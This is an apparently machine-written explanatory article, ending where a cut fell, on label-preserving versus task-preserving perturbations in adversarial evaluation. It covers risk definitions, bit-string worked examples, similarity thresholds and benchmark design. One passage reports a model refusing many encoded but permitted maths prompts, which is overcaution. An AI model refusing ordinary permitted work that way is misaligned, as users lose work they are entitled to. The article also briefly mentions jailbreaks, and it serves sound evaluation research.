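# Task-preserving and strict label-preserving perturbations in adversarial evaluation: when the correct answer must be recomputed and when it must stay fixed

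## Inputs, correct answers and two kinds of perturbation

An adversarial evaluation tests a machine-learning model by deliberately changing its inputs and checking whether it still answers correctly. The change may be slight, such as faint noise on a photograph, or obvious, such as a new number in an arithmetic problem. To score the model's response, the evaluator needs to know the correct answer for the changed input. Some changes leave the original answer correct, but others make a different answer correct, which the evaluator then has to work out.

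Researchers call an edit label-preserving when the original answer is still correct for the edited input. The broader term, task-preserving, covers any edit after which the evaluator pairs the new input with its correct answer, whether or not that answer has changed. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms this way in a study of the solved examples that people place in a language model's prompt.

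### Inputs, targets and the task mapping

An input, x, is what the model receives, such as an image, a film review or a word problem. The target, y, is the answer the evaluation counts as correct for x. In a classification task the target comes from a fixed list of labels, and in arithmetic it is a number. The task mapping, g, is the rule that assigns each input its correct target, so y = g(x). The model, f, is an attempt to reproduce g, and it makes a mistake on x when f(x) differs from g(x).

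For most tasks of interest, nobody can write g down. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) interprets g as the way a human would classify the data, and sets it to 0 for inputs that are irrelevant or nonsensical. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) takes the standard to be correct behaviour itself rather than human perception, though he accepts that human labellers may be the best available approximation to the truth in object recognition. The definitions below work on either view, because they require only that g stay fixed while the input changes.

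A perturbation is an edit that turns x into a new input, x'. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) describes perturbation-based evaluation as making a controlled change to the wording, structure, numbers or presentation of an existing benchmark example, then measuring whether the model still solves it. Adversarial evaluation overlaps with this but differs in that someone chooses the changes to make the model fail.

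The best-known definition comes from work on images and remains in use. In the version given by *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), an attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, keeps its size (measured by a chosen norm) at or below a limit ε, and succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ y. Here y is the original label, and the formula contains no check that y is still correct for x + δ. The size limit is an indirect substitute for this check. *Structure-Preserving Transformation* (2018) explains that nobody knows the true label of a new image until a person looks at it, so researchers kept the changes small enough that the new image would probably share the original's label.

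Other definitions state the condition explicitly. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) requires that x + δ have the same true label as x, and concludes that an edit that changes the true label cannot be adversarial at x. This is coherent, but it excludes every edit that changes the correct answer from adversarial evaluation.

### The sets N_task and N_label

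Qiu and colleagues keep those edits in. They start from a correct pair (x, y), with y = g(x), and define two sets of pairs that an edit may produce:

N_task(x, y) = {(x', y') : y' = g(x')}

N_label(x, y) = {(x', y) : g(x') = y}

In N_task, each new input x' must be paired with the target g(x'). N_label also requires that target to equal the original target y, so N_label is a subset of N_task.

Strict label-preserving edits are therefore a subset of the task-preserving edits in N_task. In the strict case, g(x') = y, so the correct answer stays the same. The remaining edits in N_task are label-updating, meaning that g(x') ≠ y and the evaluator recomputes the target. The paper's terminology makes this relationship easy to miss, because it also calls the strict case "target preserving" and "answer preserving", and one of its tables lists "task preserving" beside "label preserving" as though a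 dataset had to be one or the other.

The paper's main example is the sentence "I can say this film is wonderful", whose target is positive. Changing "can" to "can't" gives "I can't say this film is wonderful", whose correct target is negative. The task is still to decide whether the sentence is favourable, but the correct answer changes, so this is a label-updating edit. The target of the paraphrase "This film is wonderful, I can say that" is still positive, so this is a strict label-preserving edit. Both edited sentences, with those targets, belong to N_task, but only the paraphrase belongs to N_label.

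The negated sentence isn't necessarily negative, because someone who can't say a film is wonderful may have found it average. *Multilingual CheckList* (2022), a set of tests for language software, accepts either negative or neutral for "This is not a great aircraft". Qiu and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark introduced in *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Its sentiment task has only two classes, positive and negative, so negative is the only reasonable answer. With a third class, the same sentence might have a different target. The list of permitted answers is part of the task, so an evaluator who changes it also changes g.

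The same distinction applies to math word problems, where the answer is a number rather than a label. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, someone adds 7 marbles to 4. Stating the marbles' weight doesn't change the total, so the evaluator keeps 11 as the correct answer. If the edit had instead changed the 7 to a 9, the same addition would give 13. Barker and colleagues classify possible edits to arithmetic problems by whether they change the answer. Paraphrases and irrelevant facts leave it unchanged, while changing the numbers, or replacing "half as many" with "a third as many", requires recalculating it.

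The division between label-preserving and label-updating perturbations is exact in a few artificial settings, though not for film reviews. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) studies a model whose true target is a linear function of the input, y = θ·x/√γ, where θ is a fixed direction and γ a constant. Adding a perturbation Δ to x changes the target by θ·Δ/√γ. The label-preserving perturbations are therefore exactly those at right angles to θ, whatever their size. Any other Δ is label-updating and changes the target to θ·(x + Δ)/√γ.

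A model should give the same answer after a label-preserving edit. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) write in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* that after a label-updating edit, the model should give the new label and no longer give the old one. They add that most text-editing methods are label-preserving, because the new label depends on the task and finding it often takes manual work.

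That imbalance matters because each kind of test misses faults that the other can expose. A sentiment model that ignored the word "not" could pass any number of paraphrase tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore combines invariance tests, in which the prediction should stay the same, with tests that specify how it should change or what it should be. One of its test patterns closely resembles the film sentence: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", where the expected label is negative. Three commercial sentiment services failed 98% to 100% of the cases built on this pattern.

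In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to write small edits that usually change the correct answer. For example, a caption that correctly describes two dogs in an image becomes false when "two" is changed to "three". Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of their own method, because the usual adversarial example changes the model's decision while the correct answer stays the same. Under the definitions above, both methods sample from N_task. Adversarial examples come from its subset N_label, and the experts' edits come mostly from the rest.

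Label preservation is also easy to confuse with meaning preservation. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, distinguish them: label preservation compares the two correct answers, while meaning preservation compares the two inputs. The remark about the marbles' weight changes the meaning of the text but not the correct answer. An edit that preserves meaning, however, should also preserve the answer. Both properties depend on the edit and the task. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls meaning preservation a property of the perturbation and not of the model. The same is true of label preservation, so an evaluator cannot tell whether an edit preserved the label by checking whether the model changed its answer.

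### Edited inputs and wrong targets

So far, every pair has had a correct target. In practice, a target can be wrong whether or not anyone has edited the input. This gives four cases, shown here with the film sentence.

| | Target correct for the input shown | Target wrong for the input shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Input not edited** | Clean example: "I can say this film is wonderful", positive | Pure label corruption: "I can say this film is wonderful", negative |
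| **Input edited** | Pure input-side change: "I can't say this film is wonderful", negative; or the paraphrase, positive | Both at once: "I can't say this film is wonderful", positive |

The lower left cell holds both kinds of task-preserving perturbation. An attack confined to this cell is purely an input-side attack, because every pair it produces is a true instance of the task. In the upper right cell, the input is unchanged but someone has flipped the label. In the lower right cell, the input has changed and the label is wrong. This usually happens because the evaluator edits the sentence and keeps the old target without noticing that the edit has made it wrong.

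Keeping the original correct answer after a perturbation is not in itself an error. *perturber* (2026), a tool that makes small changes to text, comes with examples that add a typo or a doubled space to the question and leave the answer options and correct answer unchanged. A separate language model judged that each edited question meant the same as its original. If those judgements are right, the original answers are still correct and the pairs belong in the lower left cell. Keeping the original answer after a negation puts the pair in the lower right cell, where a model loses a point for correctly answering "negative".

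Qiu and colleagues argue that their definition separates changes to the input from label corruption, because each edited example carries the output of g and not a target chosen by an adversary. The definition does separate the two, and this is the main reason to adopt it. But their explanation mentions only one source of wrong targets. A target can also be wrong because it was kept after an edit changed the correct answer, and they note that an earlier attack on prompts altered task-relevant meaning while retaining the original label.

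The US standards institute NIST (2025) instead uses security terminology that classifies attacks partly by what the attacker controls. Evasion attacks modify the inputs of a model already in use. Poisoning attacks tamper with training, often through the training data. In "clean-label" poisoning, the attacker has no control over the labels of the poisoned examples, but those labels can still be wrong. For example, if an attacker edits a training sentence enough to reverse its sentiment, the unchanged label becomes incorrect.

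### The missing limit on closeness

The condition that defines N_task, y' = g(x'), places no constraint on how x' relates to the original input x. Read literally, N_task(x, y) is the same set for every starting example and contains every correctly labelled pair in the task. For "I can say this film is wonderful", it includes "as dumb and cheesy", another sentence from the paper's prompts, with the label negative, even though that sentence is not an edit of the original. N_label is narrower but has the same problem, since it includes every input whose label is y. "Show us a good time", which is positive, therefore counts as a label-preserving perturbation of the film sentence.

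N_task also needs a condition that relates x' to x, such as a limit on the distance between them. Gardner and colleagues include such a limit when they define the neighbourhood of an input x as {(x', y') : d(x, x') < ε}, where y' is the correct label of x' and d is a measure of distance. They found no formal distance that suited their text datasets, so they had experts write inputs that were similar but meaningfully different.

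The other remedy is to fix the type of edit, for instance "insert one negation", or "replace the numbers and keep the steps of the calculation", which is the rule Barker and colleagues follow. The edit then links the two inputs by construction, even if a distance measure would put them far apart. Recording where x' came from is not enough, because that doesn't limit how much may change. *SoK* (2024), for example, calls an adversarial example "grounded" if its maker created it from a harmless input, however much that input was changed. Goodfellow's preferred definition of an adversarial example requires only an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, so it doesn't need the original input x that a perturbation requires.

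The limit has a different purpose for each kind of edit. When the evaluator keeps the old label, closeness makes it more likely that the label is still correct. As Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*, "replacing a cat by a dog is not an interesting attack". Image researchers adopted the norm limit as a stand-in for visual similarity. (Rando and colleagues see no comparable limit for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its safeguards, because harmful output should never occur, whatever the input.) When the evaluator recomputes the label, replacing the cat with a dog still allows correct scoring, because the new picture has the target "dog" and belongs in N_task. But it tests nothing that an ordinary picture of a dog would not, and a difference between the model's two answers can no longer be attributed to one identifiable change.

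Similarity between the original and edited texts is also a poor guide to whether an edit changes the correct answer. Qiu and colleagues measured similarity after making their edits, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The sentiment edits, which are negations that reverse the correct answer, averaged 0.919. The edits to two sets of word problems, which are distractors that leave the answer unchanged, averaged 0.859 and 0.878. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but on these figures a similarity threshold strict enough to exclude the typical negation would also exclude the typical distractor.

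## Three answers a prediction can be compared with

An evaluator can compare a model's prediction on an edited input, f(x'), with three answers: the model's prediction before the edit, f(x); the original target, g(x); or the correct target of the edited input, g(x'). Researchers have based definitions of adversarial risk on each of these, and according to *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022), none has universal agreement. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody sorted the definitions by which answer they use and found that the same model can score very differently under them.

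### The three risks

All three definitions describe an adversary who receives a random input x and may replace it with any x' within a distance r, the adversary's budget. The risk is the probability that x has at least one permitted replacement on which the attack succeeds. Only the test for success differs:

Prediction-change risk = Pr[some x' within r of x has f(x') ≠ f(x)]

Corrupted-instance risk = Pr[some x' within r of x has f(x') ≠ g(x)]

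Error-region risk = Pr[some x' within r of x has f(x') ≠ g(x')]

Diochnos and colleagues write h for the model and c for the task mapping. The error region is the set of inputs x where h(x) differs from c(x), and error-region risk is the share of inputs that lie within the adversary's budget r of that region. The adversary may leave x unchanged, which is its only option when r is zero. Corrupted-instance risk and error-region risk then both equal the model's ordinary error rate, while prediction-change risk is zero however inaccurate the model is.

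Error-region risk compares the model's prediction on x' with the recomputed target, which is how an evaluator scores a task-preserving perturbation. Corrupted-instance risk compares it with the inherited target, whether or not that target is still correct. The usual definition for images, f(x + δ) ≠ y, is the corrupted-instance test. The attack in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* also relies on the inherited target, because the attacker searches for the δ that maximises the model's loss on the original label.

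The main weakness of prediction-change risk is that it involves no target. A model that gives every input the same label never changes its prediction, so its risk is zero at any budget. With ten labels, such a model may be right only one time in ten, and *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) sets aside this definition of robustness for that reason.

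### When the three agree

Diochnos and colleagues give two conditions, and when both hold, it makes no difference which of the three answers is used. The first is initial correctness, which means the model is right on the original input, so f(x) = g(x). The second, which they call truth proximity, is that the correct answer stays the same for every x' within the budget, so g(x') = g(x).

If initial correctness holds, f(x) and g(x) are the same answer, so prediction change and corrupted instance are the same test. If truth proximity holds, corrupted instance and error region are the same test. If both conditions hold, all three tests are the same.

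Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues still use this taxonomy in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026). They argue that accurate image classifiers and small perturbations come close to satisfying both conditions, so the three definitions are nearly equivalent in practice. This argument is reasonable for image research, but it doesn't apply when an evaluator inserts a negation or changes a number, because those edits are meant to break truth proximity.

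### What the evaluator has to know

Two of the definitions have other names in learning theory. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, calls the set of inputs within the budget a ball around x. A model is "constant-in-the-ball" robust if it gives x's correct label to every input in the ball, so no corrupted-instance attack succeeds. It is "exact-in-the-ball" robust if it matches the task mapping for every input in the ball, which rules out error-region attacks.

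An evaluator can compute prediction-change risk from the model alone. Corrupted-instance risk also requires one correct label per original input, which any labelled test set supplies. Gourdeau points out that corrupted-instance risk can use the recorded label y in place of g(x), so it works even when no single task mapping exists, for instance because two people might label the same input differently.

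Error-region risk requires the correct answer at every point in the ball, and most of those points are unlabelled. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) adds that an edited input may lie outside the natural data, where the correct label may be unavailable. All three definitions assume an adversary who finds a successful x' whenever one exists. A real attack tries only some of the candidates, so it can underestimate the risk but not overestimate it.

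| | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x') compared with | f(x) | g(x) | g(x') |
| Name in Gourdeau | none | constant-in-the-ball | exact-in-the-ball |
| Needed besides the model | nothing | the label of each original | the correct answer for every permitted edit |
| Risk of a perfect model | can be as high as 1 | can be as high as 1 | always 0 |

Besides the difficulty of labelling, the error-region definition can require knowledge that natural data don't contain. Gourdeau considers bit strings in which the first two bits are always equal. The correct answer is either the first bit or the second, but training data can't show which, because the two rules agree on every unedited string. Flipping one of those two bits makes the rules disagree. Whatever model the learner produces, its error-region risk is at least 1/2 under one of the rules.

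### A perfect model with a risk of 1

Bit strings also show how far the definitions can diverge. Let every string of n bits be equally likely, and let the correct answer be the first bit, so g(x) = x₁. Suppose the model has learned this rule exactly, and the adversary may flip one bit.

The adversary flips x₁. The prediction changes, so prediction-change risk is 1. The new prediction also differs from the original target, so corrupted-instance risk is 1. But the correct answer has changed along with the prediction, so the model is still right and its error-region risk is 0. The first bit works like the negation in the film sentence, because a correct model must change its answer when either one changes.

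A model that ignores the input and always answers 0 has a prediction-change risk of 0. Its corrupted-instance risk is 1/2, because it fails only on originals whose target was 1. Both risks are lower than the perfect model's. Its error-region risk is 1, since the adversary can always set x₁ to 1.

Gourdeau proves that this can also happen with rules that depend on several bits. A conjunction, for example, answers 1 only when k chosen bits are all 1. With one flip allowed, the correct rule has a corrupted-instance risk of (k + 1)/2ᵏ, because the attack works on the one setting where all k bits are 1 and on the k settings where exactly one is 0. The constant answer 0 has a risk of 1/2ᵏ. For three bits, these risks are 1/2 and 1/8.

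The extreme case is a parity rule, whose answer depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Flipping any of those bits changes the correct answer, so the correct rule has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 on any distribution of inputs.

### A poor model and three different scores

In the second example, the correct answer is still x₁, but the model answers 1 only when the first ten bits are all 1. The adversary may flip two bits. Later bits affect neither the correct answer nor the model's answer, so we need to count only the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely settings of the first ten.

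For error-region risk, the adversary wants a string on which the model is wrong. The model is wrong when x₁ is 1 and at least one of the other nine bits is 0. The adversary can reach such a string from any starting string by setting x₁ to 1 if it is 0 and, if the other nine bits are all 1, changing one of them to 0. This takes at most two flips, so all 1,024 strings count and the risk is 1.

For corrupted-instance risk, the count depends on the first bit:

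- If x₁ is 1, the original target is 1 and the adversary wants the prediction 0. The model already answers 0 on 511 of these 512 strings, and one flip is enough on the string of ten ones. All 512 count.
- If x₁ is 0, the original target is 0 and the adversary wants the prediction 1, which takes ten ones. Two flips are enough only if x₁ is the sole zero (1 string) or there is one other (9 strings). Ten count.

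The total is 522, and the risk is 522/1,024, or about 0.51.

Prediction-change risk is the share of strings on which the adversary can change the model's output. The model outputs 1 only on the string of ten ones, and one flip changes that. It outputs 0 on every other string, and the adversary can change this to 1 only if the string has one zero (10 strings) or two (45 strings). The risk is therefore 56/1,024, or about 0.055. All three results agree with the general theorems that Diochnos and colleagues prove for conjunctions.

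The low prediction-change figure is misleading, because the model is wrong on 511 of the 1,024 strings before any edit. Of the 56 strings that count, the model was wrong on 45 and the edit makes it right. On another 10, the edit turns x₁ from 0 to 1 and the model correctly changes its answer. The adversary can turn a right answer into a wrong one only on the string of ten ones. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises the more general question of whether a misclassified original should count as the adversarial input relative to a correctly classified neighbour.

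Corrupted-instance risk is wrong on the strings that begin with 0. The model can keep answering 0 after x₁ has changed to 1, but this error isn't counted because the inherited target is still 0. The ten strings that are counted as errors are those on which the model can correctly switch to 1.

The definitions can diverge even for very accurate models, not just for one that is wrong half the time. Diochnos and colleagues trained models on strings of 100 bits with a textbook algorithm, which starts from the conjunction of all 100 bits and drops any bit that is 0 in a training example whose answer is 1. When the correct rule used 20 or more bits, examples with the answer 1 were so rare that the 7,232 training strings almost always contained none, and the model kept all 100 bits.

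Its error rate was below 1 in 10,000. Yet for a 20-bit rule, a successful attack took about 50 flips on average under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, and about 10 under the error-region definition. With a second algorithm, which keeps its conjunctions short, the three averages were nearly equal for rules of that size. So the gap between the definitions depends on the kind of mistakes a model makes as well as their number.

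### Counting only edits that leave the truth alone

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) proposed a stricter test, under which an edit is adversarial only if the model was right on x, the correct answer is the same for x and x', and the model is wrong on x'. Diochnos and colleagues summarise this as requiring the model's answer, f(x'), to differ from both correct answers, g(x) and g(x'), and note that Suggala and colleagues also subtract the model's original error.

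The summary is accurate for two labels, the case that Suggala and colleagues analyse. If f(x') differs from both targets, both must equal the other label, so the true label cannot have changed. With more labels, the summary and the original definition can disagree. Suppose someone edits a picture of a cat until it shows a dog, and the model answers "frog". The answer differs from both targets, but the original definition excludes this case because the edit changed the true label.

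A perfect model has zero risk on either version. For the ten-bit model, the test in the summary counts the 512 strings that begin with 1, because the adversary can leave x₁ unchanged and still have a wrong answer. Subtracting the 511 original errors leaves only the string of ten ones. The first figure, 512/1,024, is how often the model is wrong on some nearby input with the same correct answer, and the second, 1/1,024, is the part of that risk the adversary caused.

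Balcan and colleagues call the version without the subtraction the constrained-adversary loss. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* treats original errors the same way: if the model is already wrong at x, a perturbation of zero counts as adversarial. This loss is the closest match to an evaluation restricted to strict label-preserving perturbations. The evaluator still has to know g(x') to decide which edits to admit, and the test cannot detect a model that fails to update its answer. Balcan and colleagues observe that robustness in the error-region sense guarantees robustness here. The converse does not hold, because on the 512 strings that begin with 0, the ten-bit model passes the constrained test and fails the error-region one.

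### Does robustness conflict with accuracy?

The choice of definition bears on the well-known claim that adversarial robustness and ordinary accuracy are inherently in tension, so that training a model to be robust can make it less accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued for this claim in *Robustness may be at odds with accuracy*. Diochnos and colleagues point out that the proof uses a corrupted-instance definition.

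The one-bit example shows how such a definition can produce a conflict by itself. Each string can be paired with the one that differs from it only in x₁, so that one flip turns either into the other. Their original targets differ, so any answer the model gives on a string is wrong for one of the two originals that string could have come from. No model can therefore have a corrupted-instance risk below 1/2. The constant model, which is wrong half the time, reaches this minimum, while the perfectly accurate model has a risk of 1. Under the error-region definition, the perfectly accurate model has a risk of 0 and the conflict disappears.

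Suggala and colleagues prove a more general result. A Bayes optimal classifier has the lowest error rate that the data allow. If such a classifier supplies the correct answers and the learner may choose any classifier, then minimising ordinary error plus any multiple of their stricter adversarial risk always yields a Bayes optimal classifier, so there is no trade-off. With the usual definition of adversarial risk, the result holds if some Bayes optimal classifier has a sufficient margin, meaning that its answer almost never changes under the perturbations the adversary is allowed. If none has, giving enough weight to robustness always lowers accuracy.

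They illustrate this with points in two square clusters, each at least 1 away from the class boundary. In each cluster, 30% of the labels contradict the majority, so the lowest possible error is 0.3. The error of their linear classifiers stayed at 0.3 for budgets up to 1. For larger budgets, it rose when they gave robustness a large weight.

This weakens the claim of an inherent conflict, but it doesn't show that accurate models will be robust. Suggala and colleagues also construct a linear classifier whose error is within two percentage points of the optimum but whose adversarial risk, on their own strict definition, is at least 95%. They conclude that robustness still requires special training. An unchanging target also doesn't remove every practical trade-off. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) proves that, with such a target and infinite data, the most accurate predictor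 is also the most robust, which leaves limited data as one possible cause of a conflict. *Get Global Guarantees* still finds that some accurate models do badly under attack and some robust ones lose accuracy.

Another response is to keep the original label and shrink the ball around x until that label is correct everywhere inside it. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) show why a single fixed radius is risky. They construct a case where a radius only slightly above the safe value makes the most accurate classifier and the most robust classifier disagree on half of all inputs. They instead require a model to keep its answer constant around x only as far as a Bayes optimal classifier does.

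Since nobody has that classifier in practice, they estimate the radius from the distance between x and the nearest example with a different label. Using at most half that distance ensures that balls around examples with different labels never overlap. In the one-bit example, the nearest such string is one flip away, so the radius is at most half a flip, which allows no edits. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) likewise adapts the region to the data and keeps the accuracy of the Bayes optimal classifier. Both approaches protect accuracy by excluding label-updating perturbations. Chowdhury and Urner state their conclusion in the title of the later version of their paper, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022).

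### Comparing probabilities at the edited input

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, apply a similar argument to probabilities. Suppose 90% of people would call a picture x a cat, and 70% would say the same of a slightly blurred version x'. Standard adversarial training compares the model's probabilities at x' with the true ones at x:

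standard robust error = average over x of the maximum over x' of KL(p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x'))

Here p gives the true label probabilities, q gives the model's, and x' ranges over the permitted edits. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero when they are equal. Training on this error pushes the model towards 90% on the blurred picture as well. A model that reproduced the true probabilities would have a positive error, which Pang and colleagues regard as a paradox. Their self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, replaces p(y|x) with p(y|x'). The correct figure for the blurred picture is then 70%, and the true distribution has zero error.

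As a training objective, this moves from the corrupted-instance test to the error-region test. It doesn't change the evaluation, because Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label stays the same under every permitted edit, as "cat" does in this example. The two tests then agree, so Pang and colleagues still score their models against the original label. They note that SCORE would allow a much wider set of edits, but an evaluator who used edits that change the most probable label would have to recompute it.

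They can't minimise SCORE directly either, because that would require knowing how the true probabilities vary with the input, so they replace KL with a true distance measure. They prove that the new error exceeds the standard one by at most C, the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within each ball. The new error is also at least the absolute difference between the standard error and C, so reducing the standard error helps only up to a point. In a toy problem where C was about 0.12, the new error began to rise once the standard error fell below C.

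For real images, Pang and colleagues kept the original target and trained with squared error instead of KL. Combined with a cap on the loss, this raised one standard method's accuracy on unedited CIFAR-10 images (small photographs in ten classes) from 81.5% to 83.8%, and its accuracy under attack from 49.1% to 49.6%. These results favour the new loss function, but they don't test the effect of recomputing targets, because every target stayed fixed. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that limited training data can still cause a trade-off.

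### When the original answer is the right one

Corrupted-instance risk still makes sense when the task is to recover the original input's label from a damaged copy, and Diochnos and colleagues chose the name to reflect this. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) describes prediction this way, with the model estimating y from inputs that someone may have corrupted.

Balcan and colleagues give an example from lending. An applicant whom the bank should approve has no reason to alter the application, but one whom it should refuse may alter it to look creditworthy. The correct decision is still to refuse, so the evaluator should compare the model's decision with g(x), even though g(x') would be "approve". If the applicant had instead paid off a debt and reported it truthfully, the same new form would describe a real change, and g(x') would be the right standard. Which case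 applies depends on whether the correct decision is determined by the form's contents or by the applicant's actual circumstances, and the evaluator can't learn this from the text of the two forms.

Prediction is harder when the target is the correct answer for the original, because the model receives only x'. Balcan and colleagues derive the conditions under which a learner can guarantee a prediction. Under the error-region definition, the learner only has to establish the correct answer for the input it receives. Under the corrupted-instance definition, it must establish the answer for every original that the adversary could have turned into that input, and those answers must all be the same.

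A risk of 1 is appropriate for the one-bit example when it is treated as a problem of this kind. If x₁ is a message and an adversary can flip it, the adversary can always fool a receiver who just reads the bit. If the bit were sent three times, the receiver could take the majority, which a single flip cannot change, and the corrupted-instance risk would fall to 0.

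## Checking that the original label is still correct

Most evaluations score the model's answer to the edited input, so an evaluator who keeps the original label assumes that g(x') = y for every edit. Some evaluators justify this assumption by choosing edits that seem unable to change the answer, or by adding only text they consider irrelevant. Others reject edited text that scores too low on a measure of similarity to the original, roughly as a distance limit restricts edits to images. The most direct check is to have people label the edited inputs.

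### Edits that keep the answer by construction

A reversible edit seems the safest choice. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 such edits, each made by a fixed program, to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. One edit reverses the order of the words, another writes the text in a zigzag across several rows, and a third alternates the words of two problems and adds an instruction to solve only one of them. Golikov and colleagues also wrote a script that undoes each edit, and checked that it recovers the original problem.

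The benchmark's instruction to decode the text before solving the problem keeps the correct answer fixed. If T is the encoding, the correct answer for T(x) is by definition g(x). Reversibility alone would not be enough, because changing "can" to "can't" is just as easy to undo, yet it reverses the correct label of the film sentence. Without the instruction, some of the edited problems would have different answers. For example, one edit replaces "least" with "most" and adds a note that "most" means "least", and without that note the correct answer would be a different number.

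Software can also corrupt a valid edit. AIME problems contain typesetting commands that begin with a backslash, and reversing the characters can put a backslash in front of the letter b. Some programs read that pair as a backspace and delete the preceding character, which could be part of a formula. Golikov and colleagues prevent this by inserting a space between the backslash and any letter that could cause this kind of error. They make the same change to the unedited problems to keep the comparison fair.

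An edited problem can be harder than the original even when its label is still correct, because the model has to decode the text as well as do the mathematics. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The correct answers were identical, so the gap comes from the decoding. Refusals can also lower scores. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52% on average, against 3% for GPT-5.4, mainly because it refused to work on many of the encoded prompts.

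Reordering offers a weaker guarantee. Independent premises mean the same in any order, but a sentence that mentions "this number" depends on an earlier one. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) reordered the steps of worked solutions, using a program that records where each variable is defined and prevents any step from using it earlier. The paper states that the final answer survives every reordering "by construction", but this holds only if the program correctly records which steps depend on which. When people checked a sample, the answer had survived in only 94.1% of the reordered solutions.

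### Adding irrelevant material

Logic can sometimes show that an addition leaves the label correct. For the Adversarial GLUE benchmark, the source of the film sentence, Wang and colleagues reused a test that appends "and true is true" to a statement. The model has to decide whether the statement follows from another text, and adding a truism can't change the answer. They also added random web addresses and user names to reviews and questions. They considered these additions valid by definition, so they didn't send them to human annotators.

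They left added strings out of one task, judging whether two questions are duplicates, because a string might affect whether the questions are equivalent. A string that is irrelevant in one task can therefore matter in another.

Shihab and colleagues inserted stock expressions of confidence, such as "Clearly" and "Without loss of generality", into worked solutions. But "Without loss of generality" is a mathematical claim that the case under discussion covers all the others, and it can be false. Remarks added to a word problem can also matter. If the problem asks how many marbles there are, mentioning their weight is harmless, but saying that two rolled away can change the answer. An evaluator who generates such remarks automatically has to check that none of them adds a condition to the question.

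### Why a similarity threshold cannot settle the matter

A program called an encoder turns each of the two texts into a vector, and the similarity score is usually the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The evaluator picks a threshold and keeps the edits that score above it.

The figures from Qiu and colleagues suggested that one negation barely changes this score, and comparisons on a single sentence confirm it. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses a long sentence saying that additional funding may be available for a grant programme. Changing "may be" to "may very well be" gives a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gives 0.98. Any threshold that accepts the harmless edit therefore also accepts the negation.

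Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested nine encoders on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and found the same pattern. A paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 scored between 0.82 and 0.95, while the negated sentence scored between 0.93 and 0.97. The negation scored higher than the paraphrase with eight encoders and the same with the ninth.

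Cao then repeated the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. In 77% of the pairs with the highest ratings, the second sentence scored closer to the first than the first sentence's negation did. In 52% of the pairs that people considered roughly equivalent, the negation scored closer. A threshold low enough to admit most paraphrases will therefore also admit many negations.

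*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) finds that shared words partly explain why encoders seem to miss negation, since a paraphrase replaces many words and a negation usually adds one. In the ordinary comparison, reversing a statement moved the vector less than paraphrasing it in all 180 cases. When the paraphrases and reversals shared equally many words with the original, reversal moved the vector more in 29 of 36 comparisons, which suggests that encoders can detect negation. The threshold still fails, because the negations in a real test will share almost all their words with the original and the paraphrases won't.

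A threshold also doesn't transfer from one encoder to another. According to *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a human similarity rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. Calibration can put the scores on a common scale, but the paper's method never changes which of two pairs scores higher, so a negation that outscored a paraphrase before calibration still does afterward. Training the encoder helps more directly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports significant gains on negation benchmarks after training on artificial examples.

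Even a perfect measure of similarity between the original and perturbed texts can't establish whether the original label is still correct, because that also depends on the task. Negating a sentence that praises a film changes its label if the task is to judge sentiment, but not if the task is to identify the topic. A score computed only from the two texts would be the same for both tasks, so it can't give the right verdict for both.

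### What human readers found in text attacks

In three audits between 2020 and 2022, people read the output of automatic text attacks. The attacks and the classifiers they targeted are now old, so the audits' percentages don't describe current programs. The figures still show how often the original label can become incorrect when an attack program's own safeguards are the only check.

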